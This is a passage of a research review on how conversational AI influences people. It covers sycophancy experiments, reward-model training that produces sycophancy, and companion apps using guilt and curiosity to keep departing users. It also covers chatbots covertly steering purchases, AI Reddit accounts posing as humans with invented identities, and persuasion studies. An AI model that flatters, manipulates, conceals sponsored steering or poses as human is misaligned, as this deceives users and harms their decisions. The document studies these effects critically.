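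A 2020 study by Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues supports this. They had 47 people chat with one of three versions of a chatbot for three weeks. People whose chatbot talked about its own supposed feelings and experiences disclosed more deeply, and the difference lasted. The groups were small, but the researchers measured disclosure by what people wrote rather than by a rating. By comparison, the self-morphed therapist in Peer and colleagues' study did not increase disclosure.

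Lee and colleagues had mental health in mind, where encouraging someone to open up may help them. A sales agent could use the same answers to choose which worries to mention next. No experiment described here tested that use, so it is conjecture that an agent could use reciprocity against the person who disclosed.

### Flattery and agreement

B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass ran the founding study of praise from a machine in 1997. They had 41 people play a guessing game with a computer that gave them feedback. Some participants knew that the computer's praise had nothing to do with how well they played, but they still felt better about their performance and about the computer than people who received neutral feedback.

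Researchers now call this behaviour in language models sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement, flattery or validation. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common it is and how it affects people.

The researchers first gave 11 models three sets of prompts and counted how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher, which seems to mean 48 percentage points because the chart shows the gap from the human baseline. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these posters had, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The third set was 6,560 statements about harmful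 actions, such as forging a signature, and the models endorsed 47% of the actions.

These rates exaggerate how often users hear approval, because for the advice requests and harmful actions, the researchers left out replies that took no explicit position. For a typical model, only 885 advice replies (29%) counted. The human rate in the Reddit comparison is zero because the researchers picked only posts where the crowd had blamed the poster. Still, a model that sides with users in half the disputes where the crowd blamed them would not be a very useful critic.

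The second part consisted of three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma taken from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title, one version had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. Afterwards, participants in all three experiments rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends.

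| Experiment | People | Change in feeling "in the right" | Change in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, reply in a warm or a neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply said to come from a human or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects shrink as the situation becomes more real, but the 95% interval for making amends in the live chat, from −0.75 to −0.22, still excludes zero. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had read sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better and were about 13% more willing to use the model again.

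Whether the model agreed with people affected how they judged the conflict. Its warm style made no detectable difference, and neither did telling them that an AI had written the reply. So a designer who removed an assistant's friendly tone would leave the stronger influence, its agreement with users, in place.

The main weakness is that Cheng and colleagues had no neutral model for comparison, so some of the gap could come from the critical version persuading people that they were wrong. The researchers acknowledge this and say that readers often took "neutral" replies as approval anyway.

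*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes some of the same researchers, added a neutral model that presented several perspectives without taking sides, and found much smaller effects. After one conversation with the sycophantic model, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend or relative understand them (d = 0.18). In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, those who had the sycophantic model reported somewhat less satisfaction with their real social lives than those who had the neutral one, 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale (d = 0.20). They didn't spend less time with other people. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic model did not make them blame the other party in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective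 less, than one with the neutral model did. Blaming the other party isn't the same as feeling in the right, but the result suggests that part of the earlier gap came from the critical model.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the economists Conlon and Schwardmann compared deciding with a chatbot to deciding without one. In their study, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or what the stock market would do. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

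The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure: it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a point if it supported the user's leaning. Yet among people who leaned in opposite directions, those who used it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. Of 249 experts asked to predict the result, 82% expected the reverse. With a more sycophantic chatbot (a 59-point difference), the moderating effect shrank enough that choices no longer differed clearly from those made without AI. In tasks with a right answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot were slightly more accurate than those who had no help.

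In both Cheng's and Conlon's experiments, a more sycophantic model left people closer to where they started than a less sycophantic one did. The results differ on whether a flattering assistant is worse than none, and the task probably matters. A chatbot that flatters someone about an investment can still mention a fact she overlooked, but if she describes a quarrel with her sister, it has only her side of the story and little to correct her with.

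Narrower experiments also suggest that agreement can keep people from learning. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule. Someone who suspects that the rule is "even numbers", for example, learns little from seeing more even numbers that fit, because a broader rule would allow them too. A popular chatbot's default replies affected people much as such confirming examples did, making them more confident but bringing them no closer to the rule. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problem-solving tasks, and a less sycophantic chatbot changed more of their wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones than a highly sycophantic chatbot did.

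Flattery can also be obvious. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated the highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than the others (d = 2.32). But recognising flattery may not fully protect people from it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who reason perfectly from the evidence they receive. Knowing that a chatbot might be flattering them made these users much less likely to become certain of something false, but some still did. The study had no human participants, so real people may do better or worse.

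### Guilt and curiosity at the moment of leaving

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and many earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. Users said goodbye in 11% to 23% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of long conversations on some platforms.

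The researchers tested six apps with 200 farewells each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then announced that it was leaving. Two of the researchers classified the replies. Excluding Flourish, a wellbeing app that never did this, 37.4% of replies used at least one of six tactics, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon or hinting at something the user would miss. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. (The abstract speaks of "real farewells", but the companions were real and the users were not.)

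The audit shows that users encounter these replies, but it doesn't establish whether the companies intended them. Some of the apps host huge numbers of characters written by users, and a character written as a jealous lover will naturally object when its partner leaves.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4. Participants then sent a farewell from a short list, and Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five messages modelled on those in the audit. They could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. The conditions were identical until Jessie's reply to the farewell, so the experiment isolates the effect of the tactic, as premise 4 requires.

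In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and said how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The neutral reply was slightly different in this experiment.

| Jessie's reply | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says there is one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
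| Complains that the user has not answered | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply did. The paper reports an increase of up to fourteenfold, but the ratio is that large because people who received a neutral goodbye hardly wrote anything more. The most effective message kept people about 80 seconds longer.

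It worked through curiosity. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect of any message, even the one in which Jessie claims to need the user. Some of the extra messages came from angry users who stayed to tell the companion off, but many others were polite. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read closely, 75% of users repeated that they were leaving, and one assured the pleading companion that it had been "more than enough".

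The curiosity message is also the most attractive one for a company, because people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye but were no more inclined to quit the app. The needy and coercive messages made them much more inclined to quit. The researchers found the curiosity result again in a nationally representative sample of 1,160 people. The effect was about as strong after a five-minute conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on having formed a bond.

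This is good evidence that an agent's manner can change behaviour without any argument. But the behaviour was minor. Participants lost a minute or two, and they had no real need to leave because the experimenters had told them to say goodbye. It is conjecture that such replies make people use an app more over months, neglect other things or spend more money. It is also unclear how guilt would affect someone who has talked to the same companion every evening for a year.

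### How training can produce these habits

As the first section noted, training on people's ratings can teach a model to flatter although nobody asked for it. A short calculation shows how strong the habit can become. The reward model, which predicts the ratings during training, usually assumes that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

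P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose raters compare two equally accurate answers and choose the one that agrees with the user 55% of the time. To predict this, the reward model has to score the agreeable answer higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for diverging from the original model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best solution multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer over the other by e^(0.20 / β).

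If β is 0.1, an illustrative value, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a model that began by agreeing half the time would end up agreeing 88% of the time. Training can thus turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Real training also rewards other things, and a developer who looks for the tendency can penalise it.

Cheng and colleagues argue that this has probably already happened in commercial models, but they did not test it. The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 after users complained that the model praised almost anything. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy.

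Training on engagement could have the same result when users say goodbye. If a companion app tested many variants of its model and kept whichever held users longest, it would favor variants that tend to say "one more thing", because of those 80 seconds. The company might see only that engagement was rising. The replies in De Freitas's audit have other possible explanations. The models learned to write from human text, including much fiction in which people beg each other to stay, and an app's instructions may also ask for an affectionate character. Flourish never used the tactics, so a companion can do without them.

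Users' preferences may limit how sycophantic assistants become. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled models, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They said it was easy to talk to and understood them best. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, and the researchers found no steady rise in sycophancy across 54 other models. Perhaps people like about as much agreement as current assistants give. If so, a company that trained its assistant only on approval would have little reason to make it more agreeable and no reason to make it less so.

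Now that these results are public, a developer whose model flatters can hardly claim not to know of the preference.

### The preferences compared

The strength ratings below are judgements about the studies in this section, not standard grades. "Unclear" means the evidence described here is not enough to tell how well a result replicates.

| Preference | Original evidence | Replication | Tested in an AI agent? |
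|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Moderate for gestures, thinner for wording | Mixed, with no effect in a small preregistered study | Gestures yes, in virtual reality. Exploitation through wording is conjecture |
| Incidental similarity | Moderate, from student experiments by one team | Unclear | Conjecture |
| Humanlike voice | Mixed | Mixed, since people may like the voice more and obey it less | Yes |
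| Voice like one's own | Moderate for a matching personality, none for a hidden vocal likeness | Unclear | Matching personality yes, with synthetic speech. A blended voice is conjecture |
| Flattery and agreement | Strong when compared with a critical AI | Effects are smaller against a neutral AI, and ordinary chatbots moderated choices compared with no AI | Yes. Deliberate commercial exploitation is conjecture |
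| Confidence and speed | Moderate for how confident an agent seems | Unclear | Yes for impressions. An effect on users' decisions is conjecture |
| Reciprocity after disclosure | Moderate | Supported by one small three-week study | Yes for disclosure. Use of the answers against the user is conjecture |
| Curiosity when leaving | Strong for short delays | Repeated by the same team in a national sample | Yes. Lasting harm is conjecture |
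| Guilt when leaving | Needy messages delay people, but not through guilt | Unclear | Yes, after one short conversation. An effect on long-term users is conjecture |

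## How influence can escape the target's notice

The third premise of the worry is that the person does not notice the influence, and so cannot correct for it. "Notice" can refer to at least five different things. A person may fail to notice:

1. the stimulus itself, such as a picture flashed too briefly to see
2. that someone tailored it to them
3. that the speaker is a machine
4. whose purpose the conversation serves
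5. that it changed their mind

A person can notice some aspects of an attempt to influence her and miss others. Someone who reads a labelled advertisement knows its purpose but may not realise that her neighbour got a different version. A user who knows she is talking to software may have no idea who pays for its recommendations.

A self-morph hides only the tailoring. The online shop's customer can look at the agent's whole face for as long as she likes, so the morph is not subliminal in the strict sense, which requires a stimulus that the person cannot consciously perceive. She knows that the face belongs to software and that the shop wants to sell her something, but not that some of the features are her own. If the blend works, she probably won't realise that it swayed her either, but the same would be true of a pleasant smile shown to every customer.

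### Subliminal influence

To test subliminal influence, psychologists flash a picture or word, called a prime, and then measure people's reaction to something else. In a 1993 study, Sheila Murphy and Robert Zajonc showed participants a smiling or frowning face just before a Chinese character and asked them to rate the character. The faces affected the ratings only when participants were unaware of having seen them.

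A post on the psychology blog Replication Index explains why this evidence is weak. In the first experiment, only 16 people saw the faces subliminally. Their average rating was 3.46 after a smile, 2.70 after a frown and 3.06 in each of two control conditions. All four comparisons with the controls were only just statistically significant, with t-values (the difference divided by its standard error) between 2.23 and 2.59, when a group of that size needs about 2.13. Even if the true effects were as large as the observed ones, a repeat of the experiment would detect any one of them only a little more than half the time. The control averages are also suspiciously similar across experiments, since they were 3.05 and 3.06 in the second.

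The wider literature on implicit priming has a similar problem. About 90% of the published results are significant, but the blog's author estimates from their distribution that only about 13% should have been. He infers that researchers left out many failures. He also failed to get such effects in his own experiments, and a reader commented that at least five close replications of the 1993 study had also failed. Most of these failures are unpublished, so they are hard to assess. They do not prove that subliminal influence is impossible, but results like these are too unreliable to support a dependable sales technique.

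The psychologist Keith Payne later could not reproduce a key result of the 1993 study, but he found that faces shown for 75 milliseconds, long enough to be clearly visible, still influenced people's ratings of the characters. So a cue can affect an unrelated judgement even when people can see it clearly. This finding is more relevant to self-morphs, which would have to work in much the same way.

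### How much of one's own face gives a blend away

Researchers can measure self-recognition by showing people a series of images that gradually blend from a stranger's face to their own, and asking whose face each one shows. The threshold is the point at which people switch answers, and it can move. In 2008 Manos Tsakiris stroked people's faces while they watched another face being stroked in the same rhythm, and afterwards they accepted more of the other person's features as their own.

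A threshold measured this way is probably lower than an unsuspecting customer's, because asking participants the question prompts them to look for themselves. The voters in the Stanford experiments were not prompted, and none of them recognised their own features in blends that were 40% their own face. Recognition therefore seems to require more than 40% when people view still photographs and have no reason to be suspicious.

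The percentage is also a poor measure of likeness, because it describes how the software mixed the photographs, not how the result looks. Suppose one customer's eyes are 10 pixels further apart than the stranger's, and another's are 2 pixels further apart. A 40% blend widens the gap between the stranger's eyes by 4 pixels for the first customer and by less than 1 for the second. The first customer is more likely to recognize herself in the result. A birthmark could make a blend noticeable at a much lower percentage.

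No study seems to have established a threshold for a face that moves and talks. A user would have longer to study it than a voter has to study a photograph, and on a video call she might see her own face beside it for comparison.

### Machines that pass for people

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, asked 1,601 Americans to read a policy argument written by GPT-4o. Among those who saw no label, 39% thought a person had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Some of the 31% were presumably guessing.

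The best-known test outside a laboratory took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there for four months. According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments. Dataconomy's *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI quiet power to persuade* (2025) reports that nobody in the community flagged them. Some readers may have had suspicions and kept quiet, so this does not show that everyone was fooled.

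Forum members can give an award to a comment that changes their mind, and the researchers used these awards to measure persuasion. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that their draft paper found the AI comments three to six times as persuasive as human ones. That figure deserves little weight because the team decided not to publish after the forum's moderators and Reddit objected, so other researchers cannot properly check the analysis. The human comments used for comparison may also have included many that people wrote in a minute.

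The experiment's use of invented identities also weakens it as evidence about hidden machines. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), a moderator points out that some accounts claimed to be a Black man or a survivor of sexual assault. Readers have good reason to give weight to first-hand experience, so the awards may reflect these lies as much as any skill the software had in arguing. To find out what effect hiding the machine had, the researchers would have needed to post the same comments under accounts labelled as AI.

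### Advertisements inside answers

Most people who use a chatbot know that it is one, but they are less likely to know whether somebody has paid to influence its advice. Users can learn to skip the advertisements on a search page because they have their own place, whereas a chatbot may help the user and promote a product in the same sentence.

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked products into its answers, choosing them to fit the conversation and a profile of the user, and compared it with the same chatbot without advertisements in an experiment with 179 people. Products came up nearly eight times per conversation on average. Between 67% and 88% of users noticed products or brands, depending on the underlying model and whether the advertisements were labelled, but fewer recognised them as advertising. Several users assumed that the chatbot mentioned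 LinkedIn or Coursera because these were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook advertising links for references, which made the answers seem more credible.

The chatbot showed a "Sponsored" label to nearly 60 of the participants. About half of them did not notice it, and only four clicked on it. The 95% interval for the share who missed it is about 36% to 62%, so even the low estimate is more than a third.

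In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), 528 people in Britain spent ten minutes asking a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels, then said which they would buy. The researchers had instructed the assistant to favour one novel without lying. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if it had favoured the other. The experiment had no neutral assistant for comparison, so this figure is the difference between favouring one novel and favouring the other. The effect of favouring either novel, compared with a neutral assistant, would be about half that if the two effects were equally strong.

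In the same study, 39% of participants missed the steering. The share would probably be higher in a real shop, because the researchers had told everyone that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and had offered a bonus for correctly identifying the steering.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used a setting closer to ordinary shopping. Its 2,012 participants browsed a catalogue of real Kindle books and chose one to receive. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of participants would choose a sponsored book if sponsorship had no effect. Some participants used a search page, and others used a chatbot built on one of five current models.

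Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The table shows the average across all participants.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
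| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chatbot that listed sponsored books first did not sell significantly more than the search page, so the persuasion, not the chat format, made the difference. Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot and 14.6% of those who talked to the discreet one reported any bias. Those who noticed bias usually named the right books.

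The figures also set a minimum for the effect on people who noticed nothing. Suppose that every one of the 22.3% who reported bias chose a sponsored book. The remaining sponsored choices then came from people who had reported none:

(61.2 − 22.3) / (100 − 22.3) ≈ 50%

So at least half of the people who noticed nothing chose a sponsored book, well above the 20% expected by chance. The same calculation gives at least 31% for the discreet chatbot. Hiding the persuasion made it weaker, which suggests that a company cannot always maximize both persuasion and concealment.

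The loss to customers is less clear. After choosing a book, they could keep it or take a dollar instead, and people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as the others. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in each group that had faced persuasion. Only about a third had chosen to keep the book before then, so roughly one in seven of those people changed their minds. The rest may have been happy with a book they would not otherwise have picked.

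### Opinions that seem to be one's own

An assistant can also influence people without addressing them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and secretly favoured one side, while a control group wrote unaided.

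People with a biased assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in their posts. Laziness alone does not seem to explain this, because they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the difference remained among those who took four to six minutes over the task. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had an effect of about the same size in the other direction (d = 0.19).

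Few people noticed that the assistant favoured one side, although 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported that side. Only 10% of those who already agreed with that side called the suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. People apparently check an argument less carefully when they like its conclusion, so an assistant that flatters users by telling them they are right may be especially hard to recognise as biased.

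Most participants also denied that the assistant had inspired or changed their argument. This does not prove that they were influenced without noticing, because many of the denials may be correct. If ten more people in every hundred call social media good, most of the hundred may not have changed their opinion at all. A better test would compare the deniers' opinions with those of a matching control group.

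Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two further experiments, published in March 2026, in which 2,582 people in total wrote about societal issues. Participants' views moved towards the AI assistant's by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, this happened even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions. Reading an argument may therefore be enough to influence people, even if they don't use it in their own post. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports that about three-quarters of participants called the biased suggestions reasonable and balanced.

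### Whether noticing helps

The third premise depends on the assumption that people who notice the influence can correct for it. In Werner and colleagues' bookshop, people who noticed the steering were still more likely to choose the book the assistant favoured, even though 96% of them correctly identified that book. The effect seemed somewhat stronger among those who had not noticed, but the evidence for that difference was weak (p = 0.09).

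They may have been acting reasonably, because the assistant was instructed to tell the truth, and a true fact about a novel is useful even when it comes from someone who wants to sell it. The comparison is also flawed because people weren't randomly assigned to notice. The assistant may have pushed harder in some conversations, which could have made its influence there both easier to notice and more effective.

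Experiments with labels and warnings avoid that flaw because researchers assign them at random. In Salvi and colleagues' study, the share of people choosing sponsored books was 5.7 percentage points lower with the "Sponsored" label and the warning. The difference was not statistically significant, but the rough 95% interval runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so they may have helped a little. They clearly did not bring the share back to the level seen with the search page.

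Gallegos and colleagues tested whether labels naming an argument's author changed its effect. Everyone read the same argument, which moved support for a policy by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Nearly everyone who was told that an AI wrote the argument believed the label, yet the argument was about as persuasive as it was with no label (a difference of 0.1 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 2.0). At most, the label could have removed about a fifth of the effect.

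Other researchers have found that AI labels do matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes a study in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human-written. In another study, people thought an adviser was less competent when they learned it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. The findings probably differ partly because the researchers measured different things. People can rate an argument as less persuasive and still move towards its conclusion, just as they can like an agent without doing what it asks.

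Warnings about tailoring have not worked much better. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which a pop-up alerted people to political advertisements written to suit their personality. The tailored advertisements were still more persuasive than untailored ones. Warnings also failed in the experiments with biased writing assistants, whether people got them before or after writing, according to the abstract reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*.

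Some warnings do reduce the influence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1, which tried to correct an economic misconception they held. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message cut the change in belief by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%), from 1.20 points to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 4. People who read it wrote more and argued more, but they trusted AI chatbots slightly less in general and became less willing to have one challenge their opinions again.

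In that experiment, though, the chatbot was defending the view most economists hold, so the warning made people resist a correction. It would presumably have made them resist a misleading chatbot too, because a general reason for distrust does not help people tell good advice from bad.

A medical task in which some of the AI's suggestions were wrong gave a more encouraging result. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, described the AI's reliability to participants as either a rate of accuracy or a risk of error. For example, "right nine times in ten" and "wrong once in ten" are equivalent, but the second wording draws attention to the failures. Stressing the risk of error made people less likely to follow incorrect suggestions and to pick up the AI's biases. The warning may have worked because participants could examine the case themselves, whereas someone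 choosing a novel can't check a recommendation this way until she has read the book.

Disclosure affects how people feel about a system. When Tang and colleagues' participants learned that the chatbot had been advertising to them, many found it manipulative and intrusive, and some said they felt tricked. Users therefore have good reason to want disclosure, and companies have reason to avoid it. But if these agents keep most of their influence after disclosure, that influence doesn't depend mainly on secrecy, and a law that only required labels would leave much of it in place.

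These results may not carry over to self-morphs. A sales pitch still contains facts after the buyer has discounted the seller's motives, but a customer who learns that an agent's face was blended with her own has no reason left to trust that face. She might stop liking it at once, or she might still like it despite knowing. The Stanford researchers found that people reacted badly to learning of such blends, but no experiment described here tested whether the knowledge changes what they choose.

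### Conversations that nobody else sees

Competitors, journalists and regulators can see a misleading poster, as can the people it misleads. Normally, only the user and the company can see a conversation with a chatbot, and each user sees only their own conversations. If two friends ask about the same product and get different advice, the cause could be how they worded their questions, something the agent has inferred about one of them, or chance, since a language model can answer the same question in several ways. Werner and colleagues note that this randomness makes chatbots harder to audit than a fixed ranking of search results.

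An investigator could test for hidden steering by opening accounts and asking the assistant the same questions many times. If a company made its assistant recommend a sponsor's brand in 25% of conversations instead of 20%, the investigator would need about 1,090 conversations with the altered assistant, and as many with an unaltered one, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But outsiders have no unaltered assistant to compare it with. Salvi and colleagues could measure the steering in their own experiment because they had decided which books were sponsored. They point out that auditing is difficult without access to a system's objectives, constraints and logs.

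Tailoring makes influence even harder to detect. If an agent pushes a product only on customers who seem lonely or short of money, testers whose accounts don't fit that description will find nothing wrong. An agent can build such a profile quickly. Tang and colleagues' system inferred users' demographics, interests and personality from no more than 30 minutes of chat. To detect a self-morph, an investigator would have to suspect a likeness and then compare the agent's face with the customer's photograph.

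The AI accounts on Reddit had posted in public, so the moderators could publish a list of them once the experiment came to light. When conversations are private, the company may hold the only complete record.

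## How much conversational AI changes beliefs and decisions

A shop that gives its agent a blended face will presumably also have it argue for buying. The face helps the shop only if it adds sales that the arguments would not bring in by themselves, so its value depends partly on how much a language model can persuade people through conversation alone. Since 2024, researchers have measured this in experiments with tens of thousands of people, mostly in text chats with no face or voice.

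### Why strangers might be hard to manipulate

Beth Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, argued that evolution should have left strangers few easy ways to manipulate us, because our ancestors lived among people who stood to gain by manipulating them, and those who were easily fooled would have lost out. She therefore did not expect a short conversation with an untrusted party to change what people do in important matters. The evidence seemed to support her. Political canvassing in the United States appeared to have little or no effect, and only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017.

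Barnes saw more potential for persuasion in long relationships. Friends and partners probably shape people's views much more than advertisements do. Human time is too scarce for a campaign to supply every voter with a human friend, but software could fill that role. Barnes imagined an assistant that is reliably right about everyday matters its user can check, so that the user comes to trust it on matters the user can't check. She also imagined a companion with as much sway over its user's opinions as a fairly charismatic, opinionated spouse. She gave each a 30% chance of becoming possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She gave a 15% chance to an agent that could win the trust of a forewarned stranger in a single conversation. She called these numbers "very made-up".

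Her evolutionary argument is about resistance to tricks. It gives no reason to expect people to ignore evidence from a well-informed chatbot, because someone who refused to learn anything from strangers would have lost out too. The argument also works badly for self-morphs, because people could evolve resistance only to tricks that somebody could play on them, and nobody in prehistory could put your features on a stranger's face. If self-morphs have little effect on decisions, as the hiring and disclosure experiments suggest, the likelier reason is that resemblance was never a strong cue.

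### Persuasion by argument

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest experiments on the subject. 76,977 UK adults chatted with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them to accept a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The effect is the difference in points between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

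A model told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's views by 8.3 points in about nine minutes. Telling it to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. Some techniques that psychologists and campaigners favour did worse than the plain instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values. Strategies that led the models to make more checkable claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

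Conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and with the larger GPT-4.5 it was 52% more persuasive. This fits Rosenberg's feedback loop, because the AI can answer a person's objections only in a conversation. But a nine-minute conversation also contains more claims than a short message. To isolate the effect of responsiveness, researchers would have to compare the conversation with an equally long text that made the same claims.

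One part of the study came closer to building the loop. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how far each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. This added 2.3 points for openly available models and about 0.6 points for commercial ones. A rich company might get further, since Barnes had estimated that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations as training data, more than 500 times as many as the study used. The improved open models also made more claims, so the selection may have worked partly by favoring replies with more information.

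Early comparisons with human persuaders did not favour AI. Jones and Bergen describe tests of Google's Gemini models in which the models did significantly worse than humans on the only task that had a human comparison. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled the available studies and found practically no difference between AI and humans (g = 0.02, where g is a version of d corrected for small samples). But results varied between studies, and most of the variation was associated with the model, the subject and the design of the conversation.

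Newer models told to use facts have since out-persuaded expert debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments supported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The 6,923 participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policy issues and were paid to prepare, for eight hours on average, and the best of them could win £1,000.

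| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI's methods | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers also estimated each person's effect separately in the first two experiments, and nobody's estimate exceeded the AI's average. That is a strong result for text chat between strangers, but it may not hold for a doctor or friend whom people already trust, or for a good salesperson in the same room.

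The AI won largely because it wrote more, and faster. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Participants found the slower AI more humanlike, but it persuaded them less. In Scott-Sharoni's experiments with voices, too, a more human manner did not bring more influence.

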